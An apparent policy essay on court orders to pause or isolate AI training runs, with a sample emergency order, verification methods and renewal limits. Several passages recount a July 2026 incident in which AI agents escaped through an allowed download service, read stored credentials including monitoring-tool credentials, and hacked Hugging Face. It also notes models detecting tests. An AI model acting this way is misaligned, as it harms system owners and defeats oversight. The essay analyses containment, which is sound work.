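> 1. **Reasons.** Sworn log entries show that machines in run 17 tried to enter computers they had no reason to contact. If the model spreads before a hearing, no later order could reliably recall it. The court telephoned Example AI's lawyer at 2:15 a.m. and heard her objections.
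> 2. **Isolation.** By 4:10 a.m., Example Cloud must block all traffic between cluster C (Building 2, Northfield) and outside networks, except:
>    - one recorded connection for engineers whom Example AI names;
>    - traffic to the checkpoint store, until the save in paragraph 3 is complete;
>    - the hospital service at the address in the attached list.
> 3. **Pause.** By 4:40 a.m., Example AI must save a checkpoint and stop run 17. It must not resume the run from any checkpoint, at any site.
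> 4. **Copies.** Everyone bound by this order must stop any transfer of run 17's weights to another site and must not start a new one.
> 5. **Evidence.** Example AI and Example Cloud must keep all weights, checkpoints and logs from run 17, and must copy a machine's disks before wiping it.
> 6. **Safety staff.** Up to six named employees may study the saved model, and may run it on machines with no outside connection.
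> 7. **Failure to stop.** If run 17 is still running at 5:00 a.m., Northfield Data Centres must cut power to racks 1 to 40. The hospital service does not use those racks.
> 8. **Report.** By 8:00 a.m., each company must file a sworn statement of what it has done, and of any copy or transfer of the weights since 9:00 p.m. on Monday.
> 9. **Other work.** This order does not restrict other models, other training runs or anything the company wishes to publish.
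> 10. **Hearing.** The court will hold a hearing on Wednesday at 2:00 p.m. The duty clerk will take urgent questions by telephone.

The order puts isolation before the pause because a model trying to get out could use the half hour needed to save a checkpoint. But if the cloud provider cut every connection at once, it might lock out the engineers, who usually work remotely, and separate the run from the storage where it saves checkpoints. The first two exceptions address these two problems.

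AI agents could escape through any connection the order still allows. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents in the July incident had no direct internet access. They escaped through an internal service that their test machines were allowed to use for downloading software. The sample order therefore gives no general permission to download updates, and someone independent should watch the three connections it does allow.

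The hospital service is there because of cases like No-IP. A judge working at night probably wouldn't know that a hospital depended on the cluster, which is another reason to call the company first. If nobody can say what else the machines do, the judge could let the provider keep a service that is separate from the training run going for an hour while the provider finds out.

### The companies that have to act

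A large developer that owns its machines, network and buildings can carry out the whole order itself. Otherwise, at least three companies are involved. The developer knows which job is run 17 and how to save it properly. The cloud provider controls the network and can cancel the developer's access. The data centre operator controls the doors, cables and electricity, but may not know what its customers are running.

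The developer should act first because it can stop the run with the least damage. The other two are useful as a check, or if the developer refuses. In May 2026 Microsoft obtained a preliminary injunction against people who had disguised malicious software as legitimate. According to Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* (2026), the order directed the domain registrar GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep a domain name out of the defendants' hands.

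A court's power over outsiders such as cloud providers and data centre operators is less certain than its power over a defendant. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed judges to order a telephone company to help with surveillance, as long as the burden was reasonable. But when Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, they argued for about six weeks before the FBI unlocked it another way. Congress should require these companies to help, and specify who pays them, before an emergency arises.

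The FRONTIER Act partly does this. A cloud provider that kept running a suspended training job after receiving notice would probably be participating in "development", and could face the same penalties as the developer. With so much at stake and no time to get advice, the provider might be too cautious and shut down everything the developer rents. An order that lists what the provider may leave running protects other customers as well as the developer.

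Each company also has to be sure that the order is real. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. Someone who could forge a pause order could cost a competitor $250,000 an hour at the rental price used earlier. The recipient should call the court on a number it already has, and the two should practise this before an emergency.

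The companies should also avoid discussing the order on systems the model may be able to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging service. Phone calls and in-person visits would be safer for the first hour.

### What happens to things already in motion

*J.G.G. v. Trump* shows how much can depend on an order's wording when people are acting within hours. On Saturday 15 March 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan detainees asked Judge James Boasberg in Washington to stop the government from deporting them under the Alien Enemies Act, the law also at issue a month later in *A.A.R.P.* Boasberg held a hearing that afternoon and recessed for about 40 minutes so the government's lawyer could find out whether any flights were leaving. Two planes took off during the recess.

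At about 6:45 p.m., Boasberg told the government's lawyer that any plane already in the air had to turn back. His written order, issued about 40 minutes later, barred the government from removing the detainees but did not mention planes, and the planes continued to El Salvador.

The government argued that only the written order counted, and that it had already "removed" the detainees once the planes left American airspace. The following month Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, although by then the Supreme Court had cancelled his TRO because the detainees had sued in the wrong place. In August an appeals court panel threw out the contempt finding. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority, thought the order was too unclear about whether "remove" meant taking people out of the country or handing them over to another government. Litigation over the finding continued.

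A pause order could run into the same problem if someone is copying the weights when it arrives. The company might say that the order forbade only new transfers, or that the weights had "left" once the first files reached another country. Paragraph 4 of the sample order therefore requires the company to stop any transfer in progress. The judge should also read the operative paragraphs aloud from the written text, so that the spoken and written orders match.

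Forty minutes is a long time on a fast network. The weights of BLOOM, the 2022 model mentioned earlier, take up about 330 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, a second, the transfer would take:

330 ÷ 1.25 = 264 seconds, or about four and a half minutes.

The judge could give the isolation order by telephone as soon as its wording was settled, and send the rest in writing afterwards. If a law allowed this, it should say plainly that the spoken order is valid, and the duty clerk should record the call.

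### Checking that the run has stopped

The sworn statement due at 8:00 a.m. makes the person who signs it personally responsible for the company's account. The account could still be wrong, because the signer may rely on an inaccurate dashboard, so an inspector would want evidence from more than one company.

For the pause, the developer's scheduling software should show when job 17 ended, and the inspector can compare that time with the electricity meter. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators can use more than 100 megawatts, so a complete stop would be obvious. But if the company had moved other work onto the machines, as a narrow order allows, the reading might hardly change. The inspector would then have to check which programs were using the accelerators.

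The cloud provider's network equipment records traffic crossing the edge of the cluster, which helps show whether the cluster is isolated. Nobody should be able to control that equipment from inside the cluster. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Somebody at the data centre can also check that a cable is unplugged, which is crude but difficult for software to fake.

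For the saved checkpoint, the company can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the file, and give it to the court on the first morning. If an expert recalculates the hash at the hearing and gets the same result, nobody has altered the file since.

A hash cannot show whether another copy exists, and no inspector can rule one out overnight. Checking the company's checkpoint list, storage records and outgoing traffic can make a hidden copy less likely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates inspections and monitoring of data centres as ready to use now, but gives its lowest rating to monitoring through software or special hardware. For the next few years, verification will probably depend on people who visit the site and know what to look for.

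Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require the company to confirm that it has complied, or require anyone to check. Congress could add both duties without delaying an order, since they would apply only after the order takes effect.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the sample order because both the intrusion and the response are well documented. Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At one stage they went from running code in one place to having administrative control over several clusters in under 13 hours. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

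| Date in July | What happened | What an order could have done |
|---|---|---|
| **9–13** | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing against OpenAI, unless somebody inside had raised the alarm |
| **16–17** | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer | Preserved records of the outside accounts the agents had used |
| **19** | A security alert reached OpenAI, which did not yet connect it with Hugging Face | Isolated the test machines, if OpenAI had reported the alert at once |
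| **20** | OpenAI found the connection, blocked the test and cut outside access | Required OpenAI to preserve evidence and let someone else check |
| **23** | OpenAI's staff reported that all work using the main model's family had stopped | Brought this forward by up to three days |
| **25** | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it | Brought this forward by up to five days |
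| **29** | OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down | Made somebody look for it sooner |

An order would not have stopped the agents during the first 13 hours, when the damage was greatest. Hugging Face could have sued unnamed defendants, as Microsoft did over Waledac, and asked the court to make other services preserve their records. That might have led to OpenAI sooner, because one of OpenAI's server names appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

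Axios reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. If an employee had reported them to an official, a judge might have had enough evidence to order the test machines isolated. It is much harder to say whether the signs would have looked serious enough at the time.

An order could have been useful from 20 July, although OpenAI was already doing much of what it would have required. That day the company cut outside network access for the test machines and began wiping and rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised. Rebuilding was sensible but can destroy evidence, so the duty to copy disks first would have mattered. The order might also have shortened the five days before OpenAI stopped training the main model. OpenAI might reply that its engineers needed that time to identify the models involved.

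An order covering the test and the machines it ran on would have reached all three models involved, so it would have worked better than an order naming a model. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found what the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, while the copies in the test had reduced safeguards. A judge who ordered OpenAI to "stop GPT-5.6 Sol" would have cut off paying customers without stopping the model that carried out most of the intrusion.

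If OpenAI had filed a sworn statement on 23 July that every model in the family was off, the checkpoint it found on 29 July would have shown that the statement was an honest mistake. The order should therefore require the company to correct its statement as soon as it learns more, and should not punish an honest mistake that the company promptly reports.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

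### Machines abroad and copies of the weights

A court order binds people and companies, so an American judge can order an American company to stop a training run on its machines in Norway. The company's engineers can usually do this from California. Stopping the run is harder if Norwegian law requires the company to keep a service running, or if a Norwegian firm owns the machines and sees no reason to obey. A foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the order.

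In the botnet cases, American courts could get jurisdiction over domain names through their registries, an advantage that an AI case usually would not have. In a 2014 case against the Shylock botnet, Magistrate Judge Ivan Davis explained that a domain name counts as located in the district of its registry, which gave his court in Virginia jurisdiction. Coreflood's operators had used registrars as far away as Australia and Singapore, but all 15 domains on the court's list in that case had registries in Virginia. A training cluster in another country has no similar control point in the United States, unless an American company runs the cloud service.

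Even so, an order at home can help people abroad. The Coreflood servers sent their stop command only to American computers. Within ten days, daily contacts from infected machines had fallen by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and more than 75 per cent overseas. The U.S. government was not certain why, but Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies everywhere could catch up with it. Estonian police also seized several older servers at the Americans' request. If agents on a cluster in Virginia were attacking hospitals in several countries, isolating that cluster would cut off all of those attacks.

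Copies of the weights are much harder to deal with. The British government's objection that the same systems would remain available elsewhere is strongest here. A judge can order the company to recover copies from its contractors, or order a known hosting company to take a copy offline. Running a very large model takes expensive machines, so the number of places to search may be manageable at first. The search would be easier if cloud providers checked who their customers are.

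If the copies have spread to personal computers, there may be no practical way to shut them all down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes stopping AI systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could stop one that has spread more widely. It suggests further research into measures such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid. No judge should order that based only on one engineer's reading of a log.

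The Coreflood method would probably not work on those copies either, because a model's weights have no built-in command to stop every copy. Developers could try to add one, but whoever stole the weights could try to remove it, and anyone who learned the command could use it against the company's customers. The owners of the attacked systems would have to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did, while investigators looked for someone a court could address an order to.

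## The hearing, expiry and renewal

The sample order for the night-time case expires automatically at noon on Thursday. To keep run 17 paused, the government must return to the judge before then and defend its reading of the logs against people who have had two days to study them. If the order had no end date, the company would have to show that its model was safe, which is much harder than pointing out gaps in the government's case.

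The deadline also encourages officials to investigate promptly. An official who must explain the log entries by Thursday has a strong reason to start looking for their cause on Tuesday.

### How courts keep a short order short

In *Pan Am. World Airways, Inc. v. Flight Engineers' Intern. Ass'n* (1962), the Second Circuit considered the time limit the most important of Rule 65(b)'s protections. It reasoned that a TRO can do serious damage before anyone has examined the parties' rights, and that the applicant's bond often does not compensate for that damage.

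The leading case on how long an order issued without notice can last is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974). Several employers accused a union of striking in breach of its contracts, and a California judge issued a TRO on 18 May 1970. The case moved to a federal court two days later. On 4 June the federal judge refused to dissolve the order, and the strike stopped. When the union struck again at the end of November, the judge held it in contempt of the May order.

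The Supreme Court ruled that the order had expired months earlier. An order issued without notice should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer". The employers argued that the judge had turned the order into a lasting injunction by refusing to dissolve it. But they had the burden of showing that they deserved an injunction, and the union's failed request to dissolve the order did not relieve them of that burden. The Court said that a judge who wants to replace a TRO with an injunction must say so clearly. Otherwise the restrained party may reasonably assume that the order ended on time.

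If an AI company asked a judge to lift a pause on day 5 and lost, it could therefore still restart the run when the order expired. Its lawyers might hesitate to rely on this if a mistake could cost $10 million a day in penalties. The cloud provider would probably hesitate too. A law could reassure both by requiring the court clerk to confirm in writing, on request, that an order has ended.

Judges sometimes keep a TRO in force past its time limit and still call it a TRO. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sampson v. Murray*, also from 1974, a probationary government employee obtained a TRO against her dismissal. After a hearing with both sides present, the judge extended it until the official who had decided to dismiss her came to testify. The Court treated this open-ended order as a preliminary injunction, so the government could appeal. If the label decided whether an order could be appealed,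 a judge could avoid review by calling every order a TRO. The Court then overturned the order because lost pay and a damaged reputation were not irreparable harm in an ordinary dismissal.

A judge in an AI case might likewise be tempted to keep a training run paused until the company's chief engineer appears. Under *Sampson*, the judge could prolong the pause for long only if the evidence would support an injunction.

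*Department of Education v. California* (2025) suggests that a TRO can be appealed even when it has an end date. Eight states had sued over cancelled teacher-training grants, and a federal judge in Boston ordered the government to keep paying them. The judge extended the order once, to 28 days in total. The Supreme Court voted five to four to treat the order as an appealable injunction. The majority said that the order had many of the hallmarks of an injunction, and that the government had strongly challenged the judge's power to order the payments. The Court then suspended the order, partly because the government was unlikely to get the money back. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the order had only three days left.

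Appeals courts normally refuse to hear an appeal from a TRO if a full hearing is close. The First Circuit did so in *State of Maine v. W Fri* (OpenJurist), even though the trial judge had set no end date, because Rule 65(b) set one. Courts would probably also refuse to hear an appeal from a three-day pause at a checkpoint, but an order to delete the weights would almost certainly be appealable at once. Cases between these are hard to predict after the 2025 ruling. Congress could settle the question for AI by allowing an appeal as soon as a judge has heard both sides and kept the order in force. The order would continue during the appeal unless the higher court suspended it.

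### Who has to prove what

The government should bear the burden at the hearing, as the employers did in *Granny Goose*. But the company holds nearly all the evidence, so the judge should require it to produce the logs, the checkpoints and the engineers who can explain them. If it refuses, the judge can infer that the evidence would have hurt its case, as courts often do when a party withholds something only it has. The government would still have to persuade the judge on the evidence as a whole.

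The company should see everything the judge saw on the first night and everything the government has learned since. The FRONTIER Act would give it all the information on which the Secretary "relied", which may leave out the information most useful to the company. If one government expert blamed a misconfigured firewall but the Secretary relied on another expert's opinion, the company might never learn of the first opinion. Prosecutors in American criminal cases have to hand over evidence that helps the defence, and an AI law should impose the same duty on the government.

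The company will also want to question the engineer who called the official. Withholding the engineer's name would probably achieve little, because only a few people could have seen those log entries. The judge can take the testimony in private and forbid the company to punish the engineer for it.

### Trade secrets and classified evidence

Most of the commercially secret evidence would belong to the company itself. The company would worry that government experts or the court's adviser might carry its training methods to a competitor. Courts regularly deal with this in patent cases by limiting who may read a document and letting experts examine software only on an offline computer in a locked room.

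The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers protect themselves from auditors in much the same way, by forbidding them from copying or removing anything and requiring them to do all their reading on the developer's premises. The auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have to describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see. Emergency hearings need the same disclosure rule. If an expert found nothing wrong but the company kept the expert away from the reward software, the judge should be told both facts.

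Classified evidence is harder to handle. The government might have an intercepted message suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is about to copy the weights, and might refuse to reveal how it got the message. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but did not require the government to reveal the classified evidence.

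In the TikTok case of January 2025, the government also gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court upheld the law against TikTok on the public record alone. Judges can evidently decide a national security question without secret evidence, at least when the public evidence is strong enough.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show the company the evidence, with no exception for classified material. It does allow redactions in published final orders and a classified annex in reports to Congress. The Secretary would apparently have to show the company the intercepted message or not use it. That protects the company well, but the government might sometimes have to drop an order that the secret evidence fully justified.

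A workable compromise would make the company's access to the evidence depend on how long the order lasts. For the first 72 hours, the judge could rely on secret evidence that the company has not seen. After that, the government would have to give the company an unclassified summary detailed enough to respond to, and show the evidence itself to a lawyer and an engineer with security clearances. Large AI companies that work for the government already employ such people. For smaller companies, the court could keep a list of cleared lawyers and engineers.

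Britain's "special advocates" are lawyers who see the secret evidence on behalf of an excluded party but usually cannot discuss it with that party afterwards. Including an engineer matters because a lawyer working alone could easily miss that an intercepted file name belongs to a public dataset and not to the model's weights.

### Independent technical advice

Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must tell both sides about any findings, and either side can question the expert. Such an expert suits an AI hearing better than an adviser who talks to the judge privately, because the company can correct a technical mistake before it affects the decision.

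Finding someone independent would be the main difficulty. The Commerce Department's evaluators would work for the applicant. The licensed verification organisations are a more natural choice, but the companies they assess would pay them. Evidently because of this risk, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how independent these organisations are from the AI industry. Many others who can read a training log own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one.

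The court could draw up a list of perhaps a dozen experts in advance, mainly from universities and national laboratories. It should publish their financial interests and pay them itself. Before the full hearing, the appointed expert could meet the two sides' experts and write down what they agree on. English courts often order such a meeting, and it can save the judge days of testimony about entries that nobody disputes.

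### What two weeks of testing can establish

Fourteen days is too short for a general verdict on whether a model is dangerous. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 has developers share certain models with the government for up to 30 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The president was worried about competition with China, so the 30-day limit reflects a political compromise and is weak evidence of how long the tests take.

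Evaluators' experience also suggests that thorough testing can take more than a few weeks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and called the results preliminary. That month the Financial Times quoted a tester of the older GPT-4 who said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Evaluators' tools have improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

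Two weeks is more likely to be enough for questions about a single incident. In that time, engineers can usually find out whether a forgotten script made the connections, which checkpoints show the behaviour, and whether a new network rule blocks it. OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents and, nine days later, found the last checkpoint of the model family involved.

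Evaluators can also load the saved checkpoint on isolated machines and repeat the task that caused the alarm. Suppose the task takes six hours and they can run 500 copies at once. That allows 2,000 attempts a day, or 20,000 in ten days. If the model never repeats the behaviour, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015 per cent, or about one attempt in 6,700.

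This offers limited reassurance because a model attempts tasks so many times during reinforcement learning. Over a million further attempts, a behaviour that occurs once in 6,700 would occur about 150 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the repeated task as it did in training, but it may behave differently if it can tell them apart.

The judge at the full hearing should ask whether the training run presents a specific danger that the company cannot contain while training continues. If the company had to prove that the model was safe in general, hardly any run could restart, and the emergency power would become a licensing system that Congress never voted for.

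### A timetable

The table sets out a timetable for an AI order. All times run from the moment the first order takes effect.

| Deadline | What has to happen | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Hour 24** | The government gives the company its evidence; the company gives the court its logs and a list of checkpoints | The judge can lift the order, or draw conclusions against the company |
| **Hour 72** | A judge hears both sides and confirms, narrows or lifts the order | The order lapses |
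| **Day 5** | The court's expert starts testing the saved checkpoint | Either side can ask the judge to step in |
| **Day 10** | The expert reports, and the experts list what they agree on | The hearing goes ahead without the report |
| **Day 14** | The judge completes a full hearing and gives a decision | The order lapses |
| **Day 44** | An injunction granted on day 14 ends, unless the government has proved its case again | The injunction lapses |
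| **Day 90** | All interim restraint ends | The company can resume |

Holding the hearing after 72 hours gives the company's engineers time to read the logs. After 24 hours they might have little to add, and the judge would again be relying on the word of the engineer whose evidence supported the first order. A week would be too long, since it is nearly a quarter of the 29-day run on the example cluster. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the company knew of the incident when the order arrived, its report would be due by the time of the hearing.

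Longer restraints need better evidence because they cost more. Using the earlier figures of $250,000 an hour in rent and $1 billion in possible harm, the first 72 hours cost $18 million and break even if the chance of harm is 1.8 per cent. The next eleven days cost another $66 million and break even at 6.2 per cent. A 30-day injunction costs $180 million and breaks even at about 15 per cent.

The judge should be able to extend the day-14 deadline once, by up to 14 days, for a good reason. Good reasons would include the company asking for more time, the company handing over its logs late, or a particular unfinished test that has a completion date and could change the decision. An extension should not be granted just because the model is still poorly understood, which will be true of every new model, or because the government's expert is busy. After *Department of Education v. California*,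 a company restrained for 28 days would have a fair chance of getting an appeals court to treat the order as an injunction.

Under the ordinary federal rules, a deadline that falls on a Saturday, Sunday or holiday moves to the next working day. If an order took effect at 3:40 a.m. on a Thursday, its 72 hours would run out early on Sunday, but it would stay in force until Monday, costing the company another $6 million in rent. An AI law should let orders expire on weekends and require a judge to be available then.

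If orders expire automatically, a dangerous run could restart because a judge fell ill or a clerk lost a document. A second judge on call would reduce that risk, and the government could ask for an early decision as the deadline approached. The remaining risk seems worth accepting, because the government's lawyers will alert a court within minutes if it misses a deadline, whereas nobody in government has much reason to notice a pause that has lasted too long.

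### Seven emergency orders for one power plant

Expiry achieves little if the same official can sign a new order on the day the old one ends, as has happened with a coal-fired power plant in Michigan. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a plant to generate electricity when the Secretary determines that an emergency exists. An order that may conflict with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the Act doesn't limit how many times the Secretary can renew it.

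The J.H. Campbell coal plant was due to retire in May 2025, but shortly before then the Secretary of Energy ordered it to keep running (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). Secretary Chris Wright issued the seventh such order on 13 November 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). It runs until 12 February 2027 (Planet Detroit, 2026, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*). By then, six renewals will have extended a 90-day emergency order to more than 20 months.

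The cost of keeping the Michigan coal plant open had passed $248 million by June 2026, or about $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). Earthjustice represented some of the challengers, but took the figures from the owner's financial filings. By November the owner put its spending at more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The Department of Energy decides whether to renew the order but does not pay these costs, which environmental groups say fall on electricity customers in the Midwest.

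Wright says the plant is needed to prevent blackouts. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) presents the latest order as a way to keep reliable power available and reduce costs. Opponents reply that nobody has shown the plant ever prevented an outage. They also argue that section 202(c) covers only temporary needs, while states and grid operators plan the long-term supply (The Regulatory Review, *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, 2026).

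The legal challenges moved far more slowly than the orders. Opponents first had to ask the Department of Energy itself to reconsider. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to the second order on 21 January 2026, about two months after that order's 90 days had ended. Michigan had to object to each new order separately. The Michigan Attorney General's *Request for Intervention, Rehearing and Stay* against the fourth order ran to about 90 pages, and the Attorney General filed another of similar length against the fifth.

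The first court hearing, on 15 May 2026, concerned only the first order (Rives, 2026). That order had expired nine months earlier. The government argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Inside Climate News.

On 11 September, nearly sixteen months after the first order, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the department. The vote was 3–0, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026). The judges objected that the department defined an emergency so loosely that federal officials could step in far more often than the Act allows, according to *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

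The department asked the full court to rehear the case. States led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the ruling had limited the department's powers at a difficult time for the grid, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The department issued the seventh order while the request was pending. An appeals court's ruling normally does not take formal effect until the court has decided such a request, so the department could say that it was not yet bound. Howland (2026) reported on 8 December, in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, that the court had denied the request. The dispute could still go to the Supreme Court.

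An AI company could sue sooner under the FRONTIER Act, once the Secretary had issued a final order. But the bill treats every renewal as a new final order, so the company might have to sue again every 90 days, much as Michigan has had to keep filing objections. Winning after sixteen months would do little for the company if its paused model had long been obsolete.

### Limiting renewal

Congress could forbid a second order based on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act does this for provisional orders but allows the Secretary to renew a final order on the facts "as they exist at the time of renewal", even if they have not changed. The ban helps stop officials from copying out the old order, but it is easier to evade when circumstances change regularly. On an electricity grid, officials can cite the coming summer or winter. AI officials would have new test results and new rival models to cite every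 month. The ban can also be too strict, because the government has good reason to continue an order if the original danger is real and nobody has fixed it, even without new facts.

Requiring stronger proof at each renewal deals with that case better. By the end of a 30-day order, the government has had another month to examine the checkpoint. If it still has only the engineer's original reading of the logs, that is evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed. The break-even figures alone do not justify a rising standard, since a second 30-day period costs about as much as the first. The judge could require a reasonable suspicion at 72 hours, serious evidence of a specific danger on day 14, and proof that the danger is more likely than not on day 44. An independent judge has to apply these standards, because a Secretary who has already renewed an order twice is unlikely to find the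 evidence insufficient the third time.

A fixed maximum is the hardest limit to evade. The company and its customers know the last possible date from the start, and nobody has to decide what counts as a new fact. Taft-Hartley injunctions have a fixed limit of 80 days. But a company could wait out the 90 days without fixing anything and then restart a dangerous run.

The timetable therefore keeps the maximum and requires stronger proof as time passes, but leaves out the ban on relying on the same facts again. To prevent the company from simply waiting, the government should be able to start a full case as soon as the judge confirms the first order, with a trial before day 90. If the government wins, the court can keep the run stopped for as long as the danger lasts. If it loses or never brings the case, it can get another order against the same run only by showing a judge that something new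 and dangerous has happened since.

The law should also let a court rule on an order that has expired, and apply the ruling to any later order that rests on the same reasoning. Otherwise a government could keep losing in court and still maintain the restrictions by replacing each order with a new one.

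## Mistaken orders and abuse of the power

Suppose the judge in the night-time case learns that a forgotten script, not the model, had been probing the other machines, and lets the order lapse on Thursday. Run 17 restarts from its checkpoint after a pause of about 55 hours. At the earlier rental price of $250,000 an hour, the pause has cost the company about $14 million, even though the engineer, the official and the judge all acted sensibly on what they knew.

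### Who pays for a mistake

Rule 65(c) requires a private applicant to provide security in advance against the harm a mistaken order could cause. The security is usually a bond, in an amount the judge sets. The risk of losing that money discourages weak applications. The bond also usually limits what the restrained party can recover. In *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983), the Supreme Court repeated the old rule that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond.

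Because the federal government does not have to post a bond, a company that a federal official wrongly stops has no bond to claim against, and its other legal options are weak. It generally cannot sue the government for negligence over a decision that involves policy judgement, and pausing a training run almost certainly involves such judgement. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, but courts seldom apply this to temporary restrictions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Equal Access to Justice Act can make the government repay legal fees, but it normally excludes companies worth more than $7 million.

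English law is similar. A private applicant for an interim injunction usually has to promise to pay for any loss the injunction wrongly causes. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a financial regulator enforcing the law did not normally have to make that promise.

There is a good reason to exempt public officials from posting a bond. They gain nothing personally from an order, and they might fail to act on a real danger if a false alarm could use up their agency's budget. But without a bond, an official has little financial reason to hesitate over a weak case, and one company bears the cost of protecting everyone else.

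Congress could instead have the Treasury pay the rent on the idle machines whenever an order proves unnecessary, without requiring proof of fault. If officials obtained ten 48-hour orders in a year and nine were false alarms, the bill would be about $108 million. That seems reasonable if the tenth prevents $1 billion of harm. The agency should pay from its own budget only if a judge finds that it had no reasonable basis for seeking the order. A company that caused the false alarm by hiding its logs should not be compensated.

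The payment should exclude lost competitive position, because those claims would be enormous and hard to check. The company would therefore still bear a real loss. Once the Treasury pays the rent, that cost drops out of Posner's formula, but a judge should still treat the pause as costly because the machines sit idle at taxpayers' expense.

### What to borrow from trade-secret seizures

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge order the seizure of property without notice to the person who holds it. Law professors who opposed the bill had warned that companies would use such seizures against smaller rivals. The Act allows seizures only in extraordinary circumstances. The applicant must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary restraining order and would destroy, move or hide the material if given notice.

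In *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), one of the first cases involving such a seizure, the judge tried an ordinary TRO before ordering US Marshals to seize a firm's contact lists. Similarly, under the sample order for run 17, the data centre cuts the power only if the company fails to stop the run.

The Act also controls what happens during and after a seizure:

- The order must provide for the narrowest seizure that will work, with as little disruption to business as possible.
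- The court, not the applicant, keeps the material, and nobody may connect a seized storage device to a network without both sides' consent.
- The court must protect the holder from publicity that the applicant generates.
- The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, at which the applicant has to justify the order.
- The applicant must give security, and anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue for lost profits and goodwill, with punitive damages for bad faith.

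Most of this could go straight into an AI law. The custody rule is especially valuable because an official who has stopped a model may be tempted to keep a copy. A judge could let the government's experts test the checkpoint on isolated machines without letting the government take it away. The seven-day limit is unnecessary if a judge has to hear both sides within 72 hours.

The publicity rule should be adjusted to let the public read the order but stop officials from making accusations that are not in it. The right to sue is harder to apply to AI orders because Congress would have to let companies claim money from the government. If it did, it would be useful to keep the word "excessive," so that a company with one dangerous training run could still recover its losses on three others that officials stopped without evidence.

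### How an official could misuse the power

An official could aim an order at a company whose owner supports the opposition, or whose competitor has friends in government. A two-day pause just before a product release might seriously damage the company. Almost any large training run will produce some strange log entries, so the official would not need to invent evidence.

Secrecy makes this easier. If the official says the main evidence is an intercepted message, the company cannot point out that the message is about something else.

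The most worrying misuse may be officials using a pause to gain control of a model. They could keep a training run stopped until the company dropped its restrictions on military use, handed over the weights or accepted a government nominee on its board. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state the conditions for lifting an order, and those conditions could become a list of such demands.

### Anthropic's case against the Defense Department

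In 2026 the US government punished an AI company after the two disagreed about who should control how its models were used. No one paused a training run, but the case shows how several of the usual safeguards function against a determined government.

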